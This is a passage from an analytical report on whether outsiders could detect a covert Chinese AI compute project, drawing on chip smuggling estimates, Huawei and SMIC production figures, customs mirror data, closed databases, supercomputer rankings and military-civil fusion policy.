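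Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the allegedly diverted chips. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other is an example of chip accounting. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

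Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk based its own total on that estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method, so the three are not independent.

A secret project can get good chips through smuggling, but smuggling is not very private, because dealers have to make themselves known to find customers and an arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. A state that makes its own chips avoids both problems.

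### The dies TSMC made for another customer

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, has also obtained foreign-made parts through another company. The main part is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Manufacturers cut dies from silicon discs called wafers. US rules ended Huawei's access to TSMC in 2020, but Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a Chinese company called Sophgo.

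TSMC knew how many dies it had made but not who would use them. Reverse engineering exposed the arrangement by showing that the dies made for Sophgo matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities, while maintaining that it had followed the rules. The discovery became public in October 2024. If Epoch AI's date for the purchases is right, the deception lasted less than a year, although the first orders may have come earlier.

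By then Huawei had a stock of more than 2 million dies, according to an estimate cited by Blablová and Rahman. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the stock at more than 2.9 million and expected it to last until about mid-2026. Huawei's later chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so the estimates differ by enough dies to make about 450,000 of these chips.

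The episode shows a weakness and a strength of counting chips made abroad. A false customer name fooled TSMC, but once outsiders had opened a chip, the company could check its own records and cut off the supply. No foreign government could expect the same help from a Chinese factory.

### What a Chinese factory need not disclose

TSMC reports its revenue from each generation of chips every quarter. Epoch AI uses those figures to estimate how many advanced wafers TSMC sold. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has large state-owned shareholders and makes most of Huawei's chips. SMIC is publicly traded, so it publishes its revenue, but it no longer breaks this down by generation. Huawei, which is private, does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes.

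An analyst therefore has to estimate each step of production:

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Blablová and Rahman report that SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is below 50% for chips of this generation, compared with 90% at TSMC. A die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, so a standard wafer has room for about 80 dies.

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If 5% of those wafers are for the 910C and 30% of the dies work, SMIC could supply enough dies for 324,000 chips a year. If the share is 10% and the yield is 50%, it could supply enough for about 1.08 million. The factory's total capacity is the same in both cases, and it would look the same from outside.

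State backing makes these assumptions harder to check. A commercial manufacturer would hesitate to make large chips if half of them failed, but a government can pay for the waste. A government can also change what the factory makes. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC uses little of its capacity for Ascend dies because smaller phone chips are better business. If the government told SMIC to make only Ascend dies, it could produce tens of millions of them a year.

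A state could thus take part of the output of a publicly known chip factory instead of building a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory infeasible for the most advanced AI chips today because the plant would be so large and complex.

### How many chips does Huawei make?

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025, US Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar estimate, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 to be deliberately generous and called that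 double the highest public estimate, although the Wall Street Journal and Patel and colleagues had both published figures that high.

| Source | Ascends in 2024 | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blablová and Rahman | 200,000 (910B only) | 400,000 | None given | Press reports of output and targets |
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | None given | 200,000 | None given | US government estimate, method not given |
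| Wall Street Journal, in TrendForce | None given | Over 800,000 | None given | Press report of planned deliveries |
| Council on Foreign Relations | None given | 800,000 | 2 million | Generous assumption to test an argument |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | About 300,000 without more foreign memory | Supplies of dies and memory |
| Epoch AI | None given | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Supplies of each kind of memory |

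The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, which may be partly because they count different things. Patel and colleagues include chips built from the TSMC dies, while a figure for what China could make by itself would leave them out. The sources also have different interests. Kessler was answering lawmakers who feared that export controls were failing, and a low figure suggested that the controls worked. *American Affairs*, a US policy journal, says that unlisted companies and selective leaks to the media make China's progress harder than ever to assess.

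The higher figure for 2025 looks more likely because it accounts for the foreign parts Huawei is known to have had. Epoch AI agrees with Patel and colleagues, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Epoch AI takes its figures for China's memory stockpile and production from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm.

The forecasts for 2026 show how quickly such work can go out of date. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall once Huawei ran out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the logic die. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed a version of its next chip, the Ascend 950, that seems to use slower memory, for the part of answering a query that needs it least. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 consists of:

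- 750,000 Ascend 950s with the slower memory
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950s with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950s with newly smuggled HBM

Half the total therefore depends on a press report of Huawei's plans for one product. Epoch AI also admits that the estimate for smuggled memory is speculative.

Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents. To get 100,000 H100-equivalents, a secret project would need about 170,000 of these chips, or 11% of the year's output. If Huawei left them out of its deliveries to known customers, outside analysts would probably not notice, because their estimates differ from one another by much more than that.

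### Chip plants under other companies' names

An analyst who watches only SMIC may also miss entire factories. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was building chip plants under other companies' names. Patel and colleagues later made a similar allegation about SiCarrier, a chip equipment maker that they say Huawei created. They believe the $2.8 billion SiCarrier had raised is going into plants that Huawei owns, runs and staffs.

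The alleged arrangement conceals who owns these plants, but not the buildings themselves. Because the United States restricts sales to certain companies by name, a plant with no acknowledged link to Huawei may be able to buy equipment that Huawei cannot.

But the spending was hard to conceal. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's purchases of chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The trade group issued its warning only about a year after the spending began. The links between the companies are still allegations, and the trade group did not establish how much the plants produce.

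If the allegations are true, the effect on the count could be large. Patel and colleagues refer to reports that these plants could together produce more wafers than SMIC by 2026. An analyst who counted only SMIC's wafers would then miss more than half of the total. The missed wafers would add few AI chips while memory was scarce, but they would matter more as China made more of its own memory.

### Which suppliers still keep records?

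Outsiders can estimate Chinese production mainly because it still depends on foreign suppliers. Purchases of HBM have been the most useful evidence. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls and the compliance deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so these purchases were enough for about 1.6 million chips, however many dies SMIC made.

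Epoch AI has used published revenue to estimate even the amount of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It looked at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which report their revenue every month and which analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It treated unusually high revenue as income from smuggling and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. The estimate is rough, but an analyst could not make even a rough one if the seller were a Chinese company with no duty to publish its revenue.

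Lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on wafers, provide a different check. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Analysts who know how many DUV machines SMIC has and how many passes each wafer needs can estimate the most it could produce. ASML would also have some idea of how heavily its machines were being used from orders for spare parts and visits by its engineers.

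Huawei has filed patents on a way to make denser chips with older machines, without EUV, by patterning a wafer four times, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Each extra pass takes more machine time, so an analyst who does not know which method a factory uses could badly misjudge its output.

Chip teardowns, in which engineers open a chip and examine its parts, can correct some of these mistakes. The teardown that exposed the Sophgo dies identified a manufacturer, and another found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C. A teardown can show a die's size, and therefore how many fit on a wafer, but not how many chips exist. It also requires a sample, and a state that built chips only for a secret project would not sell any.

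### The secret lithography machine in Shenzhen

China is working to replace these foreign suppliers, and it has kept some of that work secret. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine nearly filled a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced working chips.

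China had been open about its ambition to make its own advanced chips, but it kept the machine and the identities of its builders secret. The team included former ASML engineers, at least some of whom received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. Huawei helped coordinate thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes, and kept its own teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. To get parts, the project took apart old ASML machines and bought second-hand components, sometimes through chains of companies that concealed the final buyer.

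Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort. It had existed for most of a year when the story appeared. Reporters learned of it from people with knowledge of the project, despite the false names and the separation of teams. Some traces were already public. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, had joined a Shanghai institute, where Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.

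Outside experts did not draw the right conclusion from these traces. In April 2025, after the prototype was complete, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a machine that can make chips in quantity. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Reuters' account relies mainly on anonymous sources and does not reveal whether foreign intelligence services already knew about the prototype.

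The case is encouraging for a state that wants to hide a project's progress for a year or so, but less so for one that needs thousands of people to keep a secret for a decade.

### What happens to the count as China replaces foreign suppliers

China is further along with the older DUV machines. Reuters reported in 2026, citing a source, that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the type that SMIC relies on for its most advanced chips. Company and recruitment records showed that two of the firms involved, Aishengna and Yuliangsheng, shared an address in Shanghai. Chinese customers still provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of the year, so ASML's records remain useful, but they don't cover machines made in China.

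Memory production is growing too. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that HBM production at CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese HBM. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, a study from the Central European research institute CEIAS, estimates that CXMT is three to four years behind the world's leading memory makers and that China's logic chips are three to five years behind TSMC's.

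This lag limits what a secret project could do, but it doesn't make the chips easier to trace or count. A project that used weaker chips would need more of them and more electricity, which could make its site easier to find. As foreign parts disappear from Chinese chips, analysts will lose sales records for those parts that they could compare with their estimates of Chinese output.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. A 10% error in an outside estimate of that year's output would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than the unexplained remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten found in the world's stock.

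## What do rivals lose when a state controls the press, customs data and public records?

Outsiders use more than the sales figures of foreign chip suppliers to study AI in China. Most of the documents they use exist for ordinary reasons. Buyers publish tenders to attract bidders, customs offices keep records to collect tax, and scientists publish results to get credit. A state that closes such records to hide a project also makes work harder for its own officials, companies and researchers.

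| Record | What it can reveal about an AI project | How a state can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| News and social media | Construction, investors, complaints from neighbours | Censor domestic outlets, expel foreign reporters |
| Building and environmental permits | Location, owner, generators, water use | Keep the file secret |
| Tenders and contract notices | Buyer, price, type of chip, intended use | Buy without a public tender |
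| Company registers | Owners, directors, links between firms | Admit only domestic users |
| Customs entries | Value and timing of server and chip imports | Withhold its own figures, though not its partners' |
| Official statistics | Unusual growth in a region's electricity use or investment | End the series or publish only large totals |
| Patents, theses and papers | Hardware, methods, who works with whom | Block downloads, review work before publication |
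| Supercomputer rankings | Speed, chips and location of a machine | Keep its machines out |

Tenders are especially useful because buyers often have to explain what the equipment is for, and satellite images are poor evidence of purpose. Company registers can show which manufacturer or ministry is behind an unknown firm that leases a building.

### What China has closed since 2022

In September 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began requiring a review before companies send certain data abroad. The main cuts to foreign access came the following spring. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reports that from 1 April 2023 the academic database CNKI cut foreign users off from theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census. CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of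 the scholarly work published in China.

Company databases became harder to use from abroad at about the same time. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) says that Qichacha had required a Chinese phone number since April and that Tianyancha opened only for internet addresses in mainland China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had used Qichacha for information about China's space capabilities in its published reports. Readers abroad could no longer easily check those reports.

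Wind, a large financial data provider, cut off overseas users only partially. BNN Bloomberg (2023) found that they had lost access to its company registry, but more than ten of them could still open other data and renew their subscriptions. investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some think tanks and research firms could not renew, and that foreign access to patents and procurement documents was also limited. For anyone studying a hidden AI project, the procurement documents were probably the greatest loss.

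Secrecy seems to have been one motive for these closures. When the regulator opened its review of CNKI, it cited personal information, data on key industries, and sensitive information about important scientific and technological achievements, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that work by two Washington think tanks, CSET and CNAS, some of it on the Chinese military's use of AI, had contributed to the decision to close some databases. Around the same time, the authorities put pressure on firms that gather information for foreign clients. They detained five employees of the corporate investigator Mintz Group in March, and police questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in April, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023), a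 Reuters report.

Many of China's missing statistics have no obvious connection with military or technological secrets. Feng and Douglas (2025), in *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, counted hundreds of data points that officials had stopped publishing, including figures on land sales, foreign investment, cremations and soy sauce production. According to an extract in The Living Library, officials usually gave no reason, but the gaps appeared as the economy weakened. In one case, the statistics bureau said only that the ministry supplying the figures had stopped sharing them.

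Youth unemployment is the best-known example. The bureau stopped publishing the rate in 2023 after it reached 21.3%, saying it needed to adjust the measure (Fortune, 2025). A new series that excluded students began in January 2024. Embarrassment explains this better than secrecy does. Even so, when such series end, an analyst looking for a hidden project loses a possible check on other data. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used energy consumption to question China's reported growth, a comparison that works only while both figures are published.

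China's motives for controlling the press are also mixed. Fortune (2023) described reports that officials were pressing economists and analysts not to share bad news about the economy. In March 2020 China expelled American journalists from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, and presented this as retaliation for US limits on Chinese state media. Neither measure was meant to protect an AI project, but with fewer reporters in the country and more cautious experts, a rumour about a guarded building in a remote county is less likely to reach a foreign newspaper. Censorship cannot stop people from talking to reporters privately, which is how Reuters learned of the secret lithography machine in Shenzhen.

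### Blocked websites and ways around them

Government websites carry tenders, budgets, planning notices and officials' speeches. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official government sites in China from home internet connections in 14 countries. More than half could not be reached from abroad.

Only about 10% of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors, a practice called geo-blocking. Most of the other failures came from slow international connections and fragmented infrastructure. The deliberate blocks were concentrated in certain provinces and cities, so Brussee attributes them to local officials responding to pressure over cybersecurity rather than to a coordinated national policy.

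Chinese officials use "cybersecurity" to cover not only hacking but also the risk that harmless documents may reveal a secret when combined. For example, a tender for cooling pumps, a road closure notice and a job advertisement might together reveal where a data centre is. In 2018 an analysis on the website of the state secrets administration warned that big data was blurring the line between secret and ordinary information. It discussed foreign intelligence services and Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public sources. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government bodies to prevent leaks caused by "data aggregation".

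Reviewing each document before publication does little to reduce this risk, because nobody can know which other documents an analyst will find. Closing everything would cause problems too, since, as Brussee points out, published records help Beijing supervise local officials and fight corruption, and help businesses learn the rules. Government sites must also stay open to citizens without much technical skill, so they can't easily demand a phone number from every visitor, as a commercial database can. The main option left is to block foreign IP addresses.

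Such blocks are easy to get around. A virtual private network can make a researcher abroad appear to be in China, and in 2023 sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered some of the data from the closed databases, according to The China Project. A foreign intelligence service has better means, including stolen passwords and computers inside China. Geo-blocking therefore probably harms universities and think tanks much more than spies. Deleting a page is more effective, although someone may already have saved a copy. After a 2022 United Nations report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, the authorities removed several of the sources and later put them back without the sensitive parts.

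The loss of public research could still affect what governments believe. Tessa Baker of CSET warned in 2023 that without Chinese data, people might rely on hearsay and exaggerate China's technical progress. A classified report can correct such exaggeration inside a government, but few legislators, journalists or allies will see it.

### What Xinjiang's local offices published

Foreign researchers continued to obtain procurement documents after the closures of 2023. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined government documents from 2024 and 2025 about data centres in Xinjiang, the region where China keeps its Uyghur minority under mass surveillance. It found mentions of American and Taiwanese technology in the documents for several projects. Beijing had good reason to conceal this, since the technology was from countries that criticise the surveillance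 and restrict technology exports.

One 2024 contract was for a vocational school run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. It covered American processors, graphics cards and face-recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and curfew compliance in real time. Satellite images could not have shown this. The researchers also found that the regional subsidiary of state-owned China Telecom ran at least four data centres and had contracts with the Corps.

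The school put the details in a contract because its supplier needed to know what to deliver. Thousands of local offices make purchases like this, and officials in Beijing can't read every document for details that might interest a foreigner.

The case is weaker evidence about a classified project. The chips in the school's documents were below the threshold for US export controls, and local officials may have regarded the purchase as routine. China's procurement law exempts purchases that involve national security and secrets, so a covert AI project could buy its chips without publishing anything. But its suppliers and neighbours might be less careful. A county could still publish a tender for a new road, a water pipe or housing for 500 technicians without knowing why they were needed.

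In September, C4ADS (2026) reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, found Chinese firms openly advertising restricted chips on their websites. Public documents can identify buyers and routes, but they give no idea of how many chips reach China. Smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands, far more than the 56 that C4ADS found.

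### Both ends of a shipment

Customs records come closer to a total. When goods cross a border, the exporting country normally records them as an export and the importing country as an import. Mirror trade data are the records of a country's trading partners, which analysts use to check that country's own figures or to replace them:

estimated imports = exports that partners recorded to the country × (1 + freight and insurance)

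The last term is needed because importing countries usually include the cost of transport in a shipment's value, while exporting countries do not.

If a country stops publishing its imports of servers, rivals can still estimate them from its trading partners' export records. For example, three partners might record server exports to it of $500 million, $300 million and $200 million, or $1 billion in total. If freight and insurance add 5%, the country imported about $1.05 billion worth of servers. At a server cost of $35,000 per chip, that is enough for about 30,000 chips.

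Now suppose the partner with $300 million in exports sent the servers to a fourth country, where a dealer forwarded them as "electronic components". The partners' figures for direct server exports fall to $700 million. The estimate falls to $735 million, or 21,000 chips, and misses nearly a third of the chips.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Malaysia's and China's trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips at the price in the Supermicro smuggling case, where $2.5 billion of hardware contained about 80,000 chips.

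In this case China's own figures revealed the gap. If China had withheld them, an analyst would have had only Malaysia's $0.6 billion and might have seen nothing wrong. Importers had less reason to disguise the servers on arrival because selling restricted chips is legal in China. A state that wanted to hide the trade could stop publishing the figures or merge servers into a broader category. So when a state hides its imports, observers can find them in mirror data only if the exporters and transit countries have recorded the goods correctly.

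The gap also doesn't prove smuggling. Customs services generally record imports by country of origin and exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. So China could record a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore. Juniewicz therefore describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling.

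Mislabelling is common enough that Malaysian customs found two large cases at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026. In June officers seized 72 AI servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they stopped 30 more, worth about $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. The servers were being shipped between two Asian countries that the officials did not name. Goods that only pass through an airport's free trade zone may not appear in a country's trade statistics, even when they are labelled correctly.

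Re-exports are also hard to identify from trade data, because a surge in trade with a transit country can have an innocent cause. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Taiwan's records show only that the servers left for Malaysia. Some may have gone on to China, while others went into Malaysia's new data centres, which Chinese companies also rent.

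C4ADS had more detailed data on individual shipments. It found 50 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found. Analysts who want certainty about each shipment therefore have to work with a very small sample.

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that uses customs records to estimate how AI chips are distributed among countries. It has to add separate estimates of domestic production, because a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese laboratory uses never crosses a border. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture and the use of older chips as the two ways to evade customs analysis. China's growing chip industry therefore makes customs data less useful to rivals than censorship could. Meanwhile, the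 United States began in November 2026 to require licences for semiconductor shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which will create new records in Washington that China cannot close.

### Leaving the Top500

The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their results on a standard mathematical test. Participation is voluntary. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 until 2018, and in November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 entries, far more than any other country.

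Chinese centres then stopped entering their new leading machines in the list. The government has not explained why, but the timing suggests a link to US sanctions. The United States restricted sales to several Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2019 and to seven more in 2021, citing military uses. A high ranking would have revealed which machines had got around the restrictions and whose chips they used. Newer foreign systems gradually displaced the old Chinese ones, and by June 2025 China had fewer than 50 entries.

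Outsiders learned about the machines anyway. In October 2021 the trade publication The Next Platform reported that a new computer in China's Sunway series had passed one exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, that March. Frontier, the first American machine to pass that speed on the official list, did so in 2022. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for a simulation that used about 42 million of the new Sunway computer's processor cores. Another Chinese team soon described using more than 37 million of the machine's cores to train very large language models.

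The researchers revealed that the machine existed, much of its design and one of its uses because they wanted recognition. A national supercomputing centre serves many scientists, and their careers depend on publishing. The episode is therefore good evidence of what leaks when a state avoids publicity but does not classify the work, whereas a covert AI project would not let its staff compete for prizes.

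The list would be a limited guide to AI even if China returned to it. It ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but much slower than the 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Many companies never submit their AI clusters. Entries also become outdated quickly because the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), or more than a thousandfold every five years.

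Analysts at the Federal Reserve (2026) had to allow for these gaps when they compared countries' AI computing capacity. They treated the Chinese figures, which ran to July 2025 and covered only verified systems, as a lower bound. They left China out of a second chart, which showed capacity planned through 2030, because they had too little information. For a rival trying to judge how fast China is moving, the lack of information about planned capacity may matter more than the gaps in the count of existing systems.

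### Official computing totals and units

The Chinese government does publish a national total for AI computing power. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power cited a speech on an official Chinese website that put the total at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second, at the end of 2025. The reader did not say how precise those operations were. The number of chips implied by the total depends heavily on that precision, because an H100 performs many more low-precision operations per second than high-precision ones.

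| If the total refers to | Operations per second for one H100 | H100-equivalents in China |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.98 × 10^15 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1.6 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 0.067 × 10^15 | 24 million |

The official total cannot be a 32-bit figure, because it would then equal 24 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 20 million that ChinaTalk gives for the whole world. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million inside China, so someone who read the total as 32-bit would conclude that the country had 13 times as many chips as outsiders could find, and might suspect a huge secret programme. A comparison with the Top500 could cause even more alarm, because the total is about 900 times the speed of the fastest machine on the list. That ratio is so large mainly because the list uses 64-bit arithmetic and the machine is only one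 computer.

Chinese officials usually quote AI computing at 16-bit precision. If the official total does too, it is about 10% below ChinaTalk's count, and the alarming ratio disappears.

Differences in coverage can mislead in the same way. An official total is supposed to include everything, while the Federal Reserve's figures include only systems that someone has verified. If outsiders had verified a fifth of China's capacity, the official total would be five times theirs even if China had hidden no chips. ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is too broad for this comparison because it includes the chips rented abroad.

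The close match at 16-bit precision is only partly reassuring. ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million both by counting chips and by estimating how much computing Chinese models need, but its 90% range for the count runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It is also unclear what the official total includes. Local governments may exaggerate the capacity they report to Beijing, and the owners of smuggled or military chips may report nothing. The government could leave out a secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of the official total, and the published figure would still fit every independent estimate.

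## What does China's military-civil fusion add, and do other states have an equivalent?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people, facilities and purchasing between civilian bodies and the armed forces. It makes foreign observers less sure whom a data centre serves, though it does little to hide that the data centre exists. A secret project that a government leaves out of its published totals still needs buildings, engineers and chips, and in China a well-known company may already have all of them.

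### The policy and who runs it

The State Council set out how military-civil fusion applies to AI in a plan available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The plan calls for research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry to coordinate regularly. It also calls for AI technology to move in both directions between civilian and military use, and for the two sectors to share research platforms.

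*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007. Deng mainly wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi Jinping also wants civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces. A July 2016 guideline called for developing the economy and defence together, according to China Daily's *Military economy to boom as govt targets integrated development* (2016).

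Since 2017 a Communist Party commission headed by Xi has run military-civil fusion. In his speech at its first meeting, published in English as China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017), Xi told every province to set up an office for the work. He also asked for infrastructure in fields such as cyberspace and outer space to serve both military and civilian purposes. At its second meeting, the commission approved a plan for the defence industry and draft rules for economic projects closely related to defence, according to CGTN's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development*. Local governments also wrote plans, including Tianjin's, which CSET translated as *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*.

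Chinese leaders have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, and McFaul and colleagues could not establish why. But the policy continues under the five-year plan released in March 2026. Tang notes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that the plan promises better "green channels", which are faster routes for advanced civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

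### How soldiers and civilians share work

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees seven universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, that teach ordinary students and also carry out research for the PLA.

Companies and defence institutes also run joint laboratories. In 2018 Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, set one up for command-and-control technology with a Nanjing institute owned by the state defence company CETC. McFaul and colleagues found that the institute won five military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one worth $5.1 million. The contract titles do not show whether any of Baidu's work was used in fulfilling the contracts.

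Computing centres can also serve both military and civilian users. A military university built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, but it is in a civilian centre in Guangzhou where scientists and companies can book time. Chinese planners counted it among their successful fusion projects in *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, which covers 2016 to 2020 and is available in translation from CSET. The supercomputing centre in Jinan has been under US export restrictions since 2021 because of suspected military uses, yet it still obtains Nvidia products, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). An analyst who learns of such a purchase knows which centre received the chips but not whose programs run on them.

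The state can also demand help. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the government requisition civilian property after declaring a mobilisation. Neither law explicitly says that a company must lend part of a data centre to the military in peacetime, but few companies would want to contest such a demand. Regulators have acted against even large technology companies, stopping the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and fining Alibaba about $2.8 billion the following year.

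### What a known data centre can hide

Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 H100s at a site that foreign analysts know well, and lets a military project use 20,000 of them, the number in Parshall's example of a two-year training run of 10^27 FLOP. Satellite images, connection records and chip accounting would show nothing new, so an observer would need an insider, stolen files or a record of the payments to detect the project.

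In one documented case, Israel did secret military work in a commercial data centre. The Guardian and two partner outlets reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022, much of it in the Netherlands. Their evidence was leaked documents and sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the next month. The arrangement had lasted about three years in a country with a free press, and nothing about the buildings had revealed it. But the work was storage and analysis, and training a frontier model would probably require more of the cloud company's staff to know.

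The Chinese military can use some civilian AI without any arrangement with its developer. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a PLA unit can run them on its own computers. Private companies have done better than state-owned ones at selling tools built on these models to the PLA, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. A foreign agent inside DeepSeek might know nothing about the military's use of its models.

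### Who sells AI to the PLA?

McFaul and colleagues carried out the most detailed public study of these suppliers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Of the 1,560 organisations that won these contracts, they looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and sorted them by what they reported about their ownership.

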